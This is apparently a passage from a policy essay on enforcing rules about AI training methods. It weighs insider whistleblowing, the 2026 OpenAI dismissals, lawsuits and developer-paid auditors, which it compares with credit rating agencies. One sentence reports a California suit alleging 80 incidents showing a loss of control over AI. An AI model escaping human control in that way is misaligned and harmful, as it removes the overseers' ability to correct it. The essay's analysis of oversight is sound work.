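Employees may notice training that the company never showed an auditor. The chance that someone reports it depends on how many people know. If each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 5% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 92% when 50 people know and 14% when three do. A large stage of reinforcement learning involves many people, while one engineer could fine-tune a model on another model's solutions in an afternoon. Employees also cannot report what they have not noticed, such as Anthropic's error with the graders.

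Fear of losing their jobs could keep all insiders quiet at once. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC report. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who believe Balesni will probably be less frank with an auditor.

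The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of it. In the United States, the think tank IFP recommends that Congress legislate whistleblower protections and incident reporting for companies that automate AI research. These protections help enforce a rule on training methods only if they cover violations of that rule. An employee who reports that a company broke a voluntary promise about its training may not be protected.

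A court can also force a company to produce internal records and its staff to answer questions under oath. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit requires legal grounds and usually takes years.

### Auditors paid by developers

Some proposals would make audits a regular part of the law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to set safety standards and license independent organisations to check them. Developers could choose to seek certification from these organisations, and those certified would gain some protection from liability. Freedman argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the proposal to forbid long-term planning agents, has developed a similar scheme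 with Jack Clark of Anthropic.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl argues against this idea by comparing the auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government certified the agencies, but banks paid them and could switch to a competitor if they disliked a rating, so risky packages of loans received the highest rating. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for leniency came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete in the same way, on speed and cost, while applying the minimum standard the government allows.

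Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended outside auditing in an interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. She accepted that a badly designed programme would fail and that auditors in a voluntary programme depend somewhat on the company's goodwill. But she pointed to aviation and car safety as fields where such auditing can work well, and said that governments should at least certify the auditors. Legal protections could also make auditors more likely to get the information they need.

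This addresses concerns about access better than concerns about money. Certification did not stop the rating agencies from competing for customers who wanted lenient ratings, and commercial ties already complicate AI evaluation. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for an assessment, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such arrangements. Some nonprofits are discussing pilots they would fund themselves. This would remove the payment, but Anthropic would still choose its evaluators.

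A regulator could collect a fee from developers and assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better ways of measuring safety. That loss seems smaller for a training-method rule than for judging how dangerous a model is, because much of the work of checking the rule is tracing examples and scores to their sources. The regulator would also have to let auditors choose which runs to examine, since even a randomly assigned auditor can miss a forbidden run if the developer selects which ones to show.
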